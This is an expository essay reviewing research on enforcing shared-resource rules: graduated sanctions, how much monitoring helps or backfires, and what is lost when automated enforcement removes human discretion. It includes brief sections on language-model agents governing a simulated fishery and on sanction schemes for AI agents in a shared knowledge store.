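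The elected parties produced a much odder schedule, which punished players more for taking 3 units than for taking 4 and charged 2.7 for taking only 1. Zosh and colleagues think the winning party stopped improving its schedule once it could reliably beat its rival. This result fits poorly with Ostrom's view that users who make their own rules tend to arrive at graduated sanctions. But a contest between two vote-seeking parties is a poor model of farmers discussing their canal.

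The historical evidence doesn't fully fit the model either, since fines at Castellón also stayed within the community but were tiny. The simulation bases fines only on the size of an offence. It leaves out penalties for repeat offenders, the part of Ostrom's principle that Bayes' rule supports best, though Zosh and colleagues plan to add them in later work.

### The problem of studying survivors

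One objection to Ostrom's principles is that she drew them from institutions that had lasted. Suppose 60 out of 100 communities use graduated sanctions, but the sanctions make no difference and 30 per cent of communities survive with or without them. A researcher who visits the 30 survivors will find graduated sanctions in 18 of them and may conclude that they help communities last, even though they were equally common among the communities that disappeared.

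Adding more survivors doesn't solve this problem, but it can show whether graduated sanctions are necessary. If many communities lasted without them, they can't be. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, carried out something close to this test on the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. They looked for commons that had lasted at least 180 years and had recorded new or renewed rules in at least three different years. (Their own figures give the English commons an average recorded life of only 154 years, so they can't have applied the first criterion strictly.)

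Graduated sanctions were rare, making up about 7 per cent of sanctions in the Dutch records, 1 per cent in the Spanish and none in the English. Only 42 per cent of the recorded rule-making in the Netherlands and 45 per cent in Spain involved a sanction of any kind, compared with 79 per cent in England, where manorial courts had more control and commoners had less. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who helped make the rules needed less threat of punishment to follow them.

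When Dutch commoners used graduated sanctions, the penalties could rise steeply. At Exel in 1621, someone who kept too many sheep paid 6 stuivers per extra animal for the first offence and double for the second, and the penalty for a third was to be decided at the time. In 1806 the fine for collecting manure at Raalterwoold was 2 guilders, then 6, then 12 for every later offence. Coevorden's rules used graduated sanctions more often than those of any other common, and a quarter of these sanctions dealt with branding horses, burying dead animals and maintaining fences and ditches. Neglecting any of these tasks could quickly harm crops or livestock.

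The Spanish records lack a penalty that rises with repeated offences. Commoners preferred to vary penalties by the circumstances of the offence, such as whether it happened by day or by night, or by the status of the offender. About 27 per cent of their sanctions worked this way. This still fits Ostrom's principle, which allows for the context of an offence.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions did not play an important role, let alone a decisive one. Their evidence supports this for written rules, but it is weaker on what officials did in practice. The study covers only formal sanctions, so it would miss an official who let a neighbour off with a scolding. At Castellón, the written rules alone would not have shown the leniency that impressed Ostrom.

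To find out whether graduated sanctions help, researchers must study communities that failed to manage a commons as well as those that succeeded, as Baggio and colleagues did in 2016. According to Zosh and colleagues, that study found graduated sanctions especially useful when the rules suited local conditions and people's returns were proportional to their contributions. Zosh and colleagues also describe a study of South Korean fishing groups by Shin and colleagues (2020), which found that groups needed graduated sanctions to manage mobile species but not stationary ones. One possible reason is that fishers who overfish a moving stock are harder to identify, so honest disputes about blame are more common.

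De Moor and colleagues also cite the 2010 review of Ostrom's principles by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás among the works that credit graduated sanctions with making organisations more robust. Such a review can show how often a pattern appears across many places, but it is harder to separate the effect of one principle from the others when communities follow several at once.

Experiments avoid the survivor problem because the researcher decides which groups get which penalties and sees the failures as well as the successes. This makes van Klingeren and Buskens's result valuable, although it answers the objection only for small groups over the length of a laboratory session. For a village over 200 years, the evidence still consists of comparisons between places that differ in many other respects. Together, these studies support graduated sanctions as a useful tool in some conditions and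 give good reason to doubt that every lasting community needs them.

### Groups of AI agents

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its savings can't cover a shortfall. The agents confer, write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, penalise excessive ones, move resources between agents or expel an agent.

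Rehm tested eight models from four companies, running each model five times in each condition. When fish were plentiful, communities that could make laws avoided starvation in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for communities that couldn't. The difference is suggestive at best, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, lawmaking made almost no difference to survival.

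The agents often proposed expulsion, the last step on many human scales of punishment, but hardly ever approved it. When a preview of the law's effects named the member who would be removed, only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed. Rehm then varied how voters saw a single law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview showed that a named agent would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Telling agents that removal required due process made them less willing to approve it.

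If this result carries over to penalties for misconduct, a group of such agents would find it easier to adopt the severe steps of a scale in advance than to impose them on a particular member, which is one practical reason to write the scale down early. But expulsion in Rehm's game was mostly a way to have fewer members to feed, and the expelled members had often done nothing wrong. Rehm did not compare graduated with fixed penalties. Some of the models were small, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, so stronger systems might vote differently.

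Rehm's agents recorded a memory at the end of each round, which many AI agents don't do. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) sees this lack of memory as a basic difficulty in applying Ostrom's principle to AI agents. A person who receives a warning remembers it, worries about the next penalty and may feel ashamed. An agent without memory may start its next task without knowing it was warned. It will then behave exactly as before, unless the system shows it the warning or restricts what it can do.

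Graduated sanctions can teach the offender, which requires the offender to remember, and help the enforcer tell honest members from cheats, which requires only that the enforcer remember. If the offender forgets, the sanctions cannot teach it. They also become less useful for identifying cheats, because an agent that misreads a rule and forgets the correction will probably misread it again. If it is certain to do so, a second violation adds no information, and the probability of an honest error in the Bayesian example stays at 49 per cent however many times the agent offends.

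Counting offences is a poor way to tell a faulty agent from a hostile one. In a set of rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, Johnson proposes looking at the pattern of errors instead. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad material over good suggest an attack. Under these rules, a malfunctioning agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait longer for review, but its record of offences doesn't grow. If nobody repairs it in time, it moves to the ordinary scale of penalties.

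That scale runs from warnings to limits on how much the agent can do, then suspension, and finally a ban. The early steps may still deter agents that remember and the people who run them. For other agents, they only limit the damage. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can learn from the warning, pause the agent and fix the problem.

A banned agent may also lose little by being banned, because it has few social ties to its old identity. If its operator can register it again under a new name, every offence is treated as a first offence and receives only the lightest penalty. Johnson's rules make this less attractive by giving newcomers very little influence until they have built up a record, but this also restricts honest newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

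In Johnson's simulation with 100 agents, these rules identified sound contributions more accurately than a simple majority vote when some agents behaved badly. But the simulation didn't use the graduated sanctions, so only argument supports including them in the design so far.

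## Can less monitoring produce more trust?

Close monitoring helped build cooperation among farmers near Valencia because seeing their neighbours obey the rules gave them a reason to obey too. But two arguments suggest that monitoring can go too far. First, if people know that the enforcer will catch every violation, even opportunists obey, so the enforcer can't tell from a clean record who would behave well unwatched. Second, outside control may weaken people's own willingness to comply. The first argument needs evidence about what an enforcer can learn from people's behaviour, and the second about how control affects their motives.

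### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a fishing village of 800 people wants someone to look after its savings, and nobody can check that person's work. 640 of the villagers are trustworthy and always obey the fishing rules. The other 160 are opportunists, who cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The penalty for getting caught is 100, and the opportunists' possible gains range evenly from 0 to 100. If wardens detect a quarter of violations, the expected penalty is 25, so the 120 opportunists who could gain more than 25 will cheat. The wardens catch 30 of them.

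| Chance of detection | Opportunists who cheat | Opportunists caught | Trustworthy share of people with clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 83.1% |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 84.2% |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 83.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |

If detection is certain, everyone has a clean record, and the village knows no more about whom to trust than it would with no wardens. The wardens learn most when they detect half of the violations. Even then, they identify only a quarter of the opportunists and miss 40 violations. If 5 per cent of the trustworthy villagers break a rule by mistake, the wardens will also catch 16 of them.

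The Bayesian case for escalating penalties assumed that cheats offend every time, whatever the risk, so better detection exposes them sooner. A clean record stops being evidence of honesty only when opportunists behave well because they are likely to be caught.

Ichino and Muehlheusser (2003), in *How often should you open the door*, developed a formal version of this argument. An employer hires workers for a probation period, during which monitoring and dismissal are both free. Afterwards the employer can no longer dismiss anyone. Good workers always make an effort, while bad workers find effort costly and will shirk once their jobs are safe. Let q be the chance that the employer checks a worker during probation, t the pay that a worker receives after probation, and c a bad worker's cost of effort, which lies between 0 and 1. A bad worker shirks during probation if

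c > q × t

The employer catches no bad workers if q is at least 1/t, because none of them shirk, or if q is zero, because they all shirk but it never checks. The best rate is in between. When the costs of effort are evenly spread, it is 1/(2t), half the rate that would make everyone behave. If t is 2, for example, the employer should check a quarter of the time. Half the bad workers will then shirk, and the employer will catch a quarter of those, or one in eight of all bad workers.

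Unlike Becker's argument, this one gives a reason to leave violations undetected even when detection costs nothing. But it depends on there being a later period in which the employer can't respond to shirking. Ichino and Muehlheusser compare probation to an engagement, in which a woman who constantly watches her fiancé won't learn how he behaves when he is alone. If she could watch him just as closely throughout the marriage, and leave as easily, she would have less need to know. An enforcer that can watch people indefinitely likewise has less need to know how they behave unwatched, except where the community needs to trust someone with a task that the enforcer doesn't oversee.

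The model also assumes that people differ in how they behave when monitoring falls. Ichino and Muehlheusser cite two studies that support this. In a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, many workers took advantage of less frequent monitoring, but a significant proportion did not. At a large Italian bank, Ichino and Riphahn found that 42 per cent of new employees were never absent, while absences among the rest rose on average once probation ended. Neither study shows that watching people less at the start leads to a better choice of whom to keep, a prediction that Ichino and Muehlheusser left for later research.

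A community could instead keep detection certain and lower the penalty. If the fishing village cut its penalty from 100 to 10, 144 of the 160 opportunists would find cheating worthwhile, and the wardens would catch them all. About 98 per cent of the people with clean records would then be trustworthy, a better result than any in the table. The village would have more cheating, so this makes sense only for rules whose violation does little harm. It also fails with an opportunist who is after the savings, because that person would count losing the job as part of the penalty and behave well until the village handed over the money. Ichino and Muehlheusser's bad workers behave the same way when monitoring is frequent.

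### A weakly enforced quota in Colombia

Even if an enforcer doesn't need to know who is trustworthy, its control might make people less so. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) tested this with 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia. Most knew one another well and depended on local forests. They played for money in groups of eight and earned, on average, slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

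In each round, every player chose how many months of the year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more benefited the player but caused soil erosion that spoiled the water for the whole group. The group did best when everyone spent one month in the forest, which earned each player about 645 points. Purely selfish players would have spent six months each and earned about 155 points.

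The villagers first played at least eight rounds without talking. They averaged about 4.3 months collecting firewood, so they were already holding back for the sake of the group. Five groups then faced a rule limiting each player to one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being audited in each round, and anyone caught lost 100 points for every month over the limit. Under standard theory, even this weak enforcement should have cut selfish players' collecting from six months to five and raised their earnings by 73 per cent.

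At first the rule worked, and the average fell below two months. But players found that violations had few consequences and that others were also breaking the rule. By the last three rounds the average was back to 4.13 months, statistically no different from before. Earnings had fallen from 403 points a round at the end of the first stage to 366. The other nine groups had no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.39 months to 3.53, and their earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

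To measure concern for the group, Cardenas and colleagues calculated how far each player's choice fell below the most profitable selfish one. Under the rule, this difference shrank from 3.53 months to 1.66. Some of the change may come from the measure itself, because the expected penalty lowers the most profitable selfish choice even if players behave the same way. Penalties also account for part of the fall in earnings. At 6.25 expected points for each excess month, they would have reduced earnings by about 20 points a round, roughly half the overall drop.

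In four of the five regulated groups, players ended up making almost exactly the selfish choice, and their earnings fell from 373 points to 296. In the fifth, players moved further from selfishness and earned 641 points a round, nearly the maximum. With so few groups, this one exception makes the average uncertain.

The experiment also had several features that could discourage cooperation. The rule came from outside, audits were rare, and the players couldn't discuss the rule with one another. They knew who had been audited but not whether that person had paid a penalty, so enforcement gave them little of the reassurance that quasi-voluntary compliance depends on.

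Cardenas and colleagues suggest that weak enforcement can do more harm than none, and that stricter enforcement may not be worth its cost. An enforcer that could detect violations very cheaply could avoid weak enforcement. If everyone else obeyed, a player would gain about 43 points from the first extra month in the forest, so an audit chance above 43 per cent would have made obeying the selfish choice. The players might still have lost some of their concern for the group, but that loss would have done less harm to the forest while the audits continued.

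### A minimum requirement and a late fee

Kosfeld and Falk's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) tested control by prevention. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer some to another, the principal, who received double the amount. Before the transfer, the principal could either leave the agent free to give nothing or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

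When the principal required a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 12 on average, compared with 25 when the principal left them free. A minimum of 10 reduced the average from 23 points to about 17.5, while a minimum of 20 made little difference because it ruled out most of the smallest transfers. The principal therefore did worse with slight control than with none. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

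The agents in this game were reacting to another person's decision to limit their choices. None of them was watched more closely than the others, and there was no penalty. If distrust was what offended them, they might object less to a limit that applied to everyone from the start, because nobody would have chosen it out of suspicion of them in particular.

In *A Fine is a Price*, a well-known study of day-care centres in Israel, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) changed only the penalty. For four weeks they counted the parents who arrived late, and then they introduced a fine for twelve weeks. According to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, the study covered ten private centres in Haifa, of which six imposed the fine and four were a comparison group. Parents paid 10 shekels per child if they were more than ten minutes late.

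Late arrivals roughly doubled at the day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late, and they did not fall when the fine ended. Staff already knew which parents were late, because a teacher had to stay behind with the children. The fine sharply reduced the share of late arrivals that went unpenalised, yet more parents came late, so closing an enforcement gap can increase violations if the penalty is badly chosen.

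Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe the usual explanation, that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and displaced their social motives for arriving on time. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress that the fine gave parents information. Their agreement with the centre had left the consequences of lateness unclear, and once they learned that the consequence was 10 shekels, they no longer had to worry about something worse. On this reading, parents could have changed their behaviour without becoming any more selfish.

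Few of Castellón's irrigators treated their small fines as a price worth paying, perhaps because they faced worse penalties for serious offenses and had to live beside the people they had cheated. The Haifa fine was the same for every late arrival, so a parent who came late for the tenth time had no reason to expect a different penalty. People are less likely to treat a small first penalty as a price if they know that heavier ones will follow.

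### Replications and field evidence

Later experiments have given mixed support to the idea that control damages motivation. A working paper from Jena, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), repeated Kosfeld and Falk's low and medium control treatments three times, with 364 subjects in total. Its results "largely conflict" with the original. The damage to motivation appeared again but was mostly small. Agents may therefore dislike control but not react strongly enough to make it a bad choice for the principal.

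Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) reviewed laboratory studies from several countries and found no agreement on whether control does more harm than good. They suggest that a country's institutions might affect how people react to control, but say systematic evidence is missing. If they are right, a result from one place is a poor guide to how another community would respond to the same enforcer.

Landry, Lange and colleagues studied control outside the laboratory in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*. Using data from nearly 3,000 households, they found little support for the negative effects seen in earlier experiments. Their sample is much larger than the five regulated groups in Colombia, but it covers households dealing with a market rather than neighbours sharing a forest. The safest reading is that outside control sometimes displaces people's willingness to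 comply, and that nobody can yet reliably predict when.

### Behind the factory curtain

Watching people can also lead them to hide useful conduct. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes a very large mobile-phone factory in China whose open floor let managers see the assembly lines easily. Student researchers who worked on the lines found that workers had developed faster methods than the official ones. The workers went back to the official methods when managers came near, so managers mostly saw people following the rules.

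Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines. Output on these lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent because workers could use their own methods and try new ones without having to hide them. Constant observation by managers had slowed the work and kept the managers from learning how to improve it.

The curtains changed who could watch the work as it happened, but the workers behind them could still see one another, and the company still counted the phones they made. The curtains may also have helped by reducing distractions. And the hidden violations benefited the company, whereas stealing water or overfishing does not benefit the group whose rules it breaks. An enforcer that screened fishers from view would still need some way to find out how many fish were left.

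### The case for certain detection

Criminologists have good evidence that a higher chance of detection reduces offending. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (2013) reviewed deterrence research and found much more consistent support for the effect of certain punishment than for that of severe punishment. The evidence for certainty mainly concerns the chance of being caught, rather than the chance of conviction or imprisonment after arrest. These findings fit the older studies that Becker used and support combining close monitoring with mild penalties.

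Hawaii's HOPE programme tried this combination with people on probation, many of whom used drugs. They took frequent random drug tests, and a violation quickly led to jail, usually for a few days. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, compared people randomly assigned to HOPE with others on ordinary probation. After a year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the others. The HOPE group was also much less likely to test positive for drugs.

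But Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, tested similar programmes with about 1,500 people in four other American jurisdictions and found no overall reduction in new arrests. The effect of mild but certain penalties may depend on local officials, the people under supervision or other parts of the original programme. The replication weakens the claim that such penalties work everywhere, but it doesn't show that less monitoring would have worked better.

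Game theory offers another reason to prefer good information. Suppose two neighbours each gain 10 a week by cooperating, and there is always a 90 per cent chance that they will still be neighbours the following week. Their cooperation is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 to each. If either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. A neighbour who is certain to be caught stands to lose 0.9 × 100 = 90, so cooperation can last if the gain from cheating is below 90. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, the expected loss is 9, and a gain of 10 makes cheating worthwhile.

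In *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Kandori (1992) proved that more accurate public signals about players' past actions can only enlarge the set of outcomes the players can sustain. The larger set can still include bad outcomes, so accurate information makes cooperation easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. The players also have to share the information, so a superintelligent enforcer that detected everything and kept the results to itself would not help neighbours rely on one another in this way.

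This result is consistent with the argument about clean records because the two involve different kinds of trust. Kandori's players need to know what others have done, and better monitoring helps them find out. The fishing village wanted to know what someone would do unwatched, which is harder to learn when detection is nearly certain. Ostrom's irrigators mostly needed the first kind of knowledge, since a farmer who could see that his neighbour's gate was shut did not have to judge his neighbour's character.

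Online communities often need more than goodwill. In *Institutions and Trust in Commons*, Beckenkamp writes that Wikipedia began with great enthusiasm and a reluctance to impose controls, which faded as vandalism and self-serving edits increased. He argues that sanctions must be strong enough to deter people who intend to cheat, but not so strong that they signal mistrust of the whole community. Light penalties under good monitoring could meet both conditions, provided members see the monitoring as legitimate.

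### Being watched, being punished and who is watching

The studies changed different parts of enforcement, so they can't all be evidence about monitoring.

| Evidence | What changed | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ichino and Muehlheusser (theory) | How often the employer checks | Being watched |
| Nagin's review | Mostly the chance of being caught | Being watched, with a penalty to follow |
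| HOPE and its replication | Frequent tests with quick, short jail terms | Being watched and being punished |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | A fine for lateness that staff already noticed | Being punished |
| Kosfeld and Falk | A minimum imposed by the other player | Who imposes control, and prevention |
| Bernstein | Whether managers could see the work | Who is watching |
| Cardenas and colleagues | An outside rule with rare audits and fines | All three together |

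Only the clean-record argument directly supports letting violations go undetected, and it matters only where people will later have to act unwatched. The Haifa result is a reason to choose penalties carefully, which a community could do while still detecting every late parent. Bernstein's workers benefited from being hidden from their managers, even though they still worked beside their colleagues. This suggests that a community may care more about who receives the information than about how much an enforcer sees.

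None of these experiments involved an enforcer that detected almost everything, rarely made mistakes and answered to the people it watched. The Colombian audits, for example, were rare and came from outside. People might accept monitoring by such an enforcer, as irrigators accepted the ditch-riders, or they might resent it, as Kosfeld and Falk's agents resented the minimum. To find out, researchers would have to vary the chance of detection and the choice of enforcer separately while holding the penalty fixed.

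## What is lost when nobody can decide to overlook an offence?

A community may trust its enforcer completely and still want someone to have the authority to overlook an offence. Rules are written in general terms, so they sometimes forbid conduct that nobody wants to punish. Custers imagines a man who breaks the speed limit while his wife is in labour beside him. A speed camera records the car, and he is fined automatically. A court can cancel the fine once he explains, but a police officer at the roadside could have looked through the car window and let him go.

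The man gets justice in the end, but only after the time and trouble of going to court, and some people in his position would pay the fine instead. He would have lost more if a device had held the car to the limit, because the couple would have reached the hospital later and no court could have made up for the delay.

### Rules that forbid too much

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it forbids acts that do none of the harm it exists to prevent. The ban on crossing against a red light prevents collisions, but it also covers someone who crosses an empty street at three in the morning. Custers notes that the traffic lights at many quiet junctions are now switched off at night for this reason.

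Writing exceptions into the rule helps only up to a point. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, quote Plato's view that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ and human affairs keep changing. The paper's examples show how long a list of exceptions would have to be. A restraining order might keep someone from getting home because the only route crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. In a case borrowed from Patrick Lin, a self-driving car obeys the ban on crossing a double yellow line, stops abruptly for a small branch and causes a crash with the drivers behind. Even a lawmaker who had thought of childbirth would probably have missed the branch. Each exception would also need its own limits, such as how fast an expectant father may drive.

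Lawmakers tend to write a short rule and leave unusual cases to police, prosecutors and courts. For many crimes the law allows a necessity defence, which excuses people who broke a rule to avoid a worse harm than the one the rule is meant to prevent. But this defence helps people only after they have been charged, while an officer who overlooks the offence spares them the charge as well.

To use this discretion well, an officer has to judge how likely an excuse is to be genuine. Let q be that probability, a the harm of penalising someone with a good excuse, and b the harm of letting off someone without one. Overlooking the offence does less harm on average if

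q × a > (1 − q) × b

which is the same as

q > b ÷ (a + b)

If a wrongful fine does 200 units of harm and a wrongful let-off does 50, the officer should overlook the offence whenever the excuse has more than a 20 per cent chance of being true. If the penalty is only a warning, which does 10 units of harm when wrongful, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. A community with very light first penalties, such as the bottle of sake in the Japanese villages, therefore loses less when nobody can overlook a first offence. Prevention has no equally mild version, because the couple on the way to hospital suffer the full harm of having a car that cannot go faster.

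### Turning a speed limit into code

Even a speed limit, a rule that consists of a single number, leaves much to decide when its enforcement is automated. In 2013 Hartzog, Conti, Lisa Shay and John Nelson reported an experiment in which 52 programmers, each working alone, automated the enforcement of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks to write software that would issue mock tickets. The driving data came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

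The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same hour-long drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets on such a trip. At most two police cars were on duty along the route on any given day, and often there were none.

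The programmers had to choose how to count offences. Suppose a car records its speed once a second. The driver goes slightly over the limit three times, for 100, 60 and 20 seconds, and goes 15 km/h over it once, for 20 seconds.

| How the program counts offences | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 200 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 4 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 km/h above the limit | 1 |
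| The same, but only if the stretch lasts at least 30 seconds | 0 |

All four programs apply the same limit to the same drive without error, and the wording of the limit doesn't settle which of them is right. Police officers answer such questions case by case, and most ignore speeds a few miles per hour over the limit. Someone has to answer them in advance for every driver before software can enforce the limit. In the real data, the car drifted over the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would have punished a driver who was trying to comply.

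According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed. All but one said no, and she would accept it only if she could build in an exemption for herself.

These programmers had no legal training, but *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that included law students. Fifteen teams each turned part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool that would tell users how the law applied to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student, and the rest had only computer scientists. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law harsher than it was, even when the team included a law student, and the participants did not notice their errors. Practising lawyers might have done better than students, and a superintelligent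 enforcer would presumably misread fewer statutes than either. But reading the law accurately would not settle how strictly to enforce it, so someone would still have to choose a row in the table above.

Major League Baseball spent seven years on a rule that looks just as simple. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the space a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, by the position of the batter's body. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) found that the zone in practice had always been a mixture of this definition and the umpires' judgment. The league tested cameras that could call every pitch, but in 2025 the system enforced a zone that differed from the rulebook's. The league settled on a format in which umpires make the calls and teams can appeal to the machine until they have lost two appeals. In a league survey, 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred this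 format, 38 per cent wanted umpires alone and 8 per cent wanted full automation. Among fans, 23 per cent wanted full automation.

The survey shows that most people who knew the game well wanted a human to make the first decision, even when a machine was available to make every decision. It can't show that people want enforcers to forgive offences, because an umpire who is generous to a pitcher always disadvantages the batter.

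### Inefficiency as a safeguard

Hartzog and colleagues propose deliberately keeping some of the slowness of human enforcement. They divide enforcement into three stages: surveillance, analysis (which ends in a decision about guilt), and action (which carries out the penalty). When a government automates one stage, it should preserve a proportionate amount of inefficiency and human judgment in the others. If cameras do the surveillance, people should review what the cameras flag. If software decides who is guilty, a person should check the decision, and if penalties go out automatically, people should hear the appeals.

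Hartzog and colleagues also want to keep other kinds of friction in enforcement. The law can stop a system from doing everything it is technically able to do, as it does when police need authorisation for a wiretap. Citizens can take countermeasures, such as wearing a mask to defeat facial recognition, and Hartzog and colleagues think the law should sometimes protect their right to do so.

The proposal is partly meant to avoid an awkward choice. If a system detects every offence, the authorities must either punish them all or openly ignore some they know about. To ignore offences consistently, they would need principles of forgiveness that a designer could write down in advance. Hartzog and colleagues hope that a less efficient system would remove the need to settle such principles.

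But a backlog is a poor substitute for judgment, because it protects people like the man with the wife in labour only by luck. Suppose cameras record 1,000 violations, of which 100 have a good excuse. If an overworked office has time to penalise only 400 and picks them at random, it will penalise about 40 people with good excuses and let off about 540 without them. If officers instead look at every case and judge four out of five correctly, they will penalise about 20 people with good excuses and let off about 180 without them, so they make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

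The stricter the software is, the harder it is for people to review every case. Washington, D.C. issued more than 580,000 automated speeding tickets in 2013, against roughly 80,000 from police officers, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Speeding into the Future*. At two minutes each, reviewing all the automated tickets would take about 19,300 hours, or ten to eleven full-time staff. At the same rate, a program that issued 500 tickets for one commute would create more than 16 hours of review. Reviewers under that pressure would probably approve whatever the software recommended. Hartzog and colleagues cite evidence that people already tend to rely on automated decisions, even when they suspect a malfunction.

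### How broken rules might improve the law

Hartzog and colleagues mostly defend discretion for the sake of the person in front of the officer. Custers argues that it also benefits the legal system as a whole, and he builds the argument on a comparison with evolution. A species with more genetic variation has a better chance of surviving when its surroundings change, because some of its members may already suit the new conditions. He thinks something similar is true of law:

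1. Society changes, so rules that were once fair can become unfair or pointless. Dutch laws, for example, undergo amendment every five years on average.
2. People break rules, and officials sometimes choose not to enforce them. These departures are the legal counterpart of genetic variation.
3. Some departures reveal that a rule no longer suits the society it governs.
4. Legislators and courts select among the results. They may keep the rule, reinterpret it or repeal it.

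If technology prevents or punishes every departure, Custers expects officials to miss these signals. The rules would grow rigid, and the public would lose respect for them and eventually for the legal system. Prevention is the more serious threat because courts can develop the law only through the cases that reach them, and an offence nobody can commit produces no cases.

His main example is blasphemy. Many Western countries once made it a crime to show contempt for God or sacred objects. In the 1970s and 1980s the authorities stopped enforcing these laws because they no longer considered them a priority. Many of these countries, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, have since repealed them.

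The order of events fits the argument, but it doesn't prove that non-enforcement led to repeal. Declining religious belief could have caused both. Non-enforcement may have delayed repeal in some places, since few people campaign against a law that never affects them. If prosecutors had charged every blasphemer, legislators might have had to consider repeal sooner, but courts would have convicted people under a law that most of the public no longer supported.

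The example is also more about discretion than failed detection. Blasphemy is often public, and Custers attributes the change to the priorities of investigators and prosecutors, who could have kept enforcing the laws but chose not to.

### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

A violation can change the law only if someone sees it, understands why it happened and persuades a legislator or judge to act, whereas a mutation can spread through a species unnoticed because parents pass it on to their young. If a driver speeds down an empty road at night and nobody finds out, the legislature learns nothing about whether the limit is too low. Custers's argument therefore supports letting people break some rules, finding out when they do, and responding mildly enough that breaking them remains a realistic option. It gives little support to leaving violations undetected.

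Penalised violations can also supply information, as the mass entry into Hirano's closed commons did. Heavy and certain penalties would suppress most of this information because hardly anyone would dare to break the rules, but that is an objection to the size of the penalty.

Custers admits that departures from the rules are usually not a good thing, just as most mutations don't help a species. Evolution doesn't guarantee improvement either, since it favours whatever suits present conditions. But he argues that variation is valuable because it gives lawmakers options. This is reasonable, but the violations that provide those options also do harm. If one violation in 1,000 exposes a fault in a rule, and correcting the fault is worth 5,000 units, the violations are worth tolerating only if each does less than 5 units of harm on average. Once a few violations have exposed the fault, further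 ones of the same kind add harm and very little information.

Violations are also unreliable evidence that a rule is bad, because people break rules most often when they gain from it, whether or not the rule is sound. Widespread speeding may mean that the limit is too low, or only that drivers like to arrive early and ignore the risk to others. To tell which, a legislature would need to know how many crashes the speeding caused. An enforcer could help to answer that question by recording every trip, but not if it ignored speeding.

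Legislators can also learn how to improve a rule without anyone breaking it. They can read complaints, study other countries' laws or suspend a rule in one town for a year and see what happens. These methods work best when the people complaining have some political influence. Custers points to apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation in the United States, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves. The people harmed by those rules often had to disobey before anyone would negotiate with them. Excluded groups may therefore have no effective way to question a rule unless they can break it.

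### Making the rule fit every case

Discretion would be unnecessary if the rule were right in every case. Günther discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Porat for "personalised law", which would tailor rules to individuals as doctors tailor treatment to patients. For road traffic, the legislature would set only the goal, such as safe and uninterrupted travel for everyone. AI would then adjust each driver's speed limit from moment to moment, so in theory no driver would need an officer to overlook an offence.

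Günther thinks perfect lawmaking and perfect compliance are false ideals. One difficulty he identifies is that lawmakers can only partly predict how a rule will apply to cases unlike those they already know. More data reduces this problem but does not remove it. A system that knew the driver's age and the state of the road would still set the wrong speed limit for the couple on the way to hospital if it did not know the woman was in labour. To do without discretion, it would need to know everything that might count as an excuse, including things people have good reason to keep private.

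Personalised rules would also make it harder for people to check on one another. The irrigators near Valencia could do this because the same order of turns applied to everyone. If each driver had a different limit that changed by the minute, nobody at the roadside could tell who was speeding. People would have to rely on the system's reports that others were obeying. Those reports would reassure them less than checking for themselves, and Ostrom thought such reassurance kept people cooperating.

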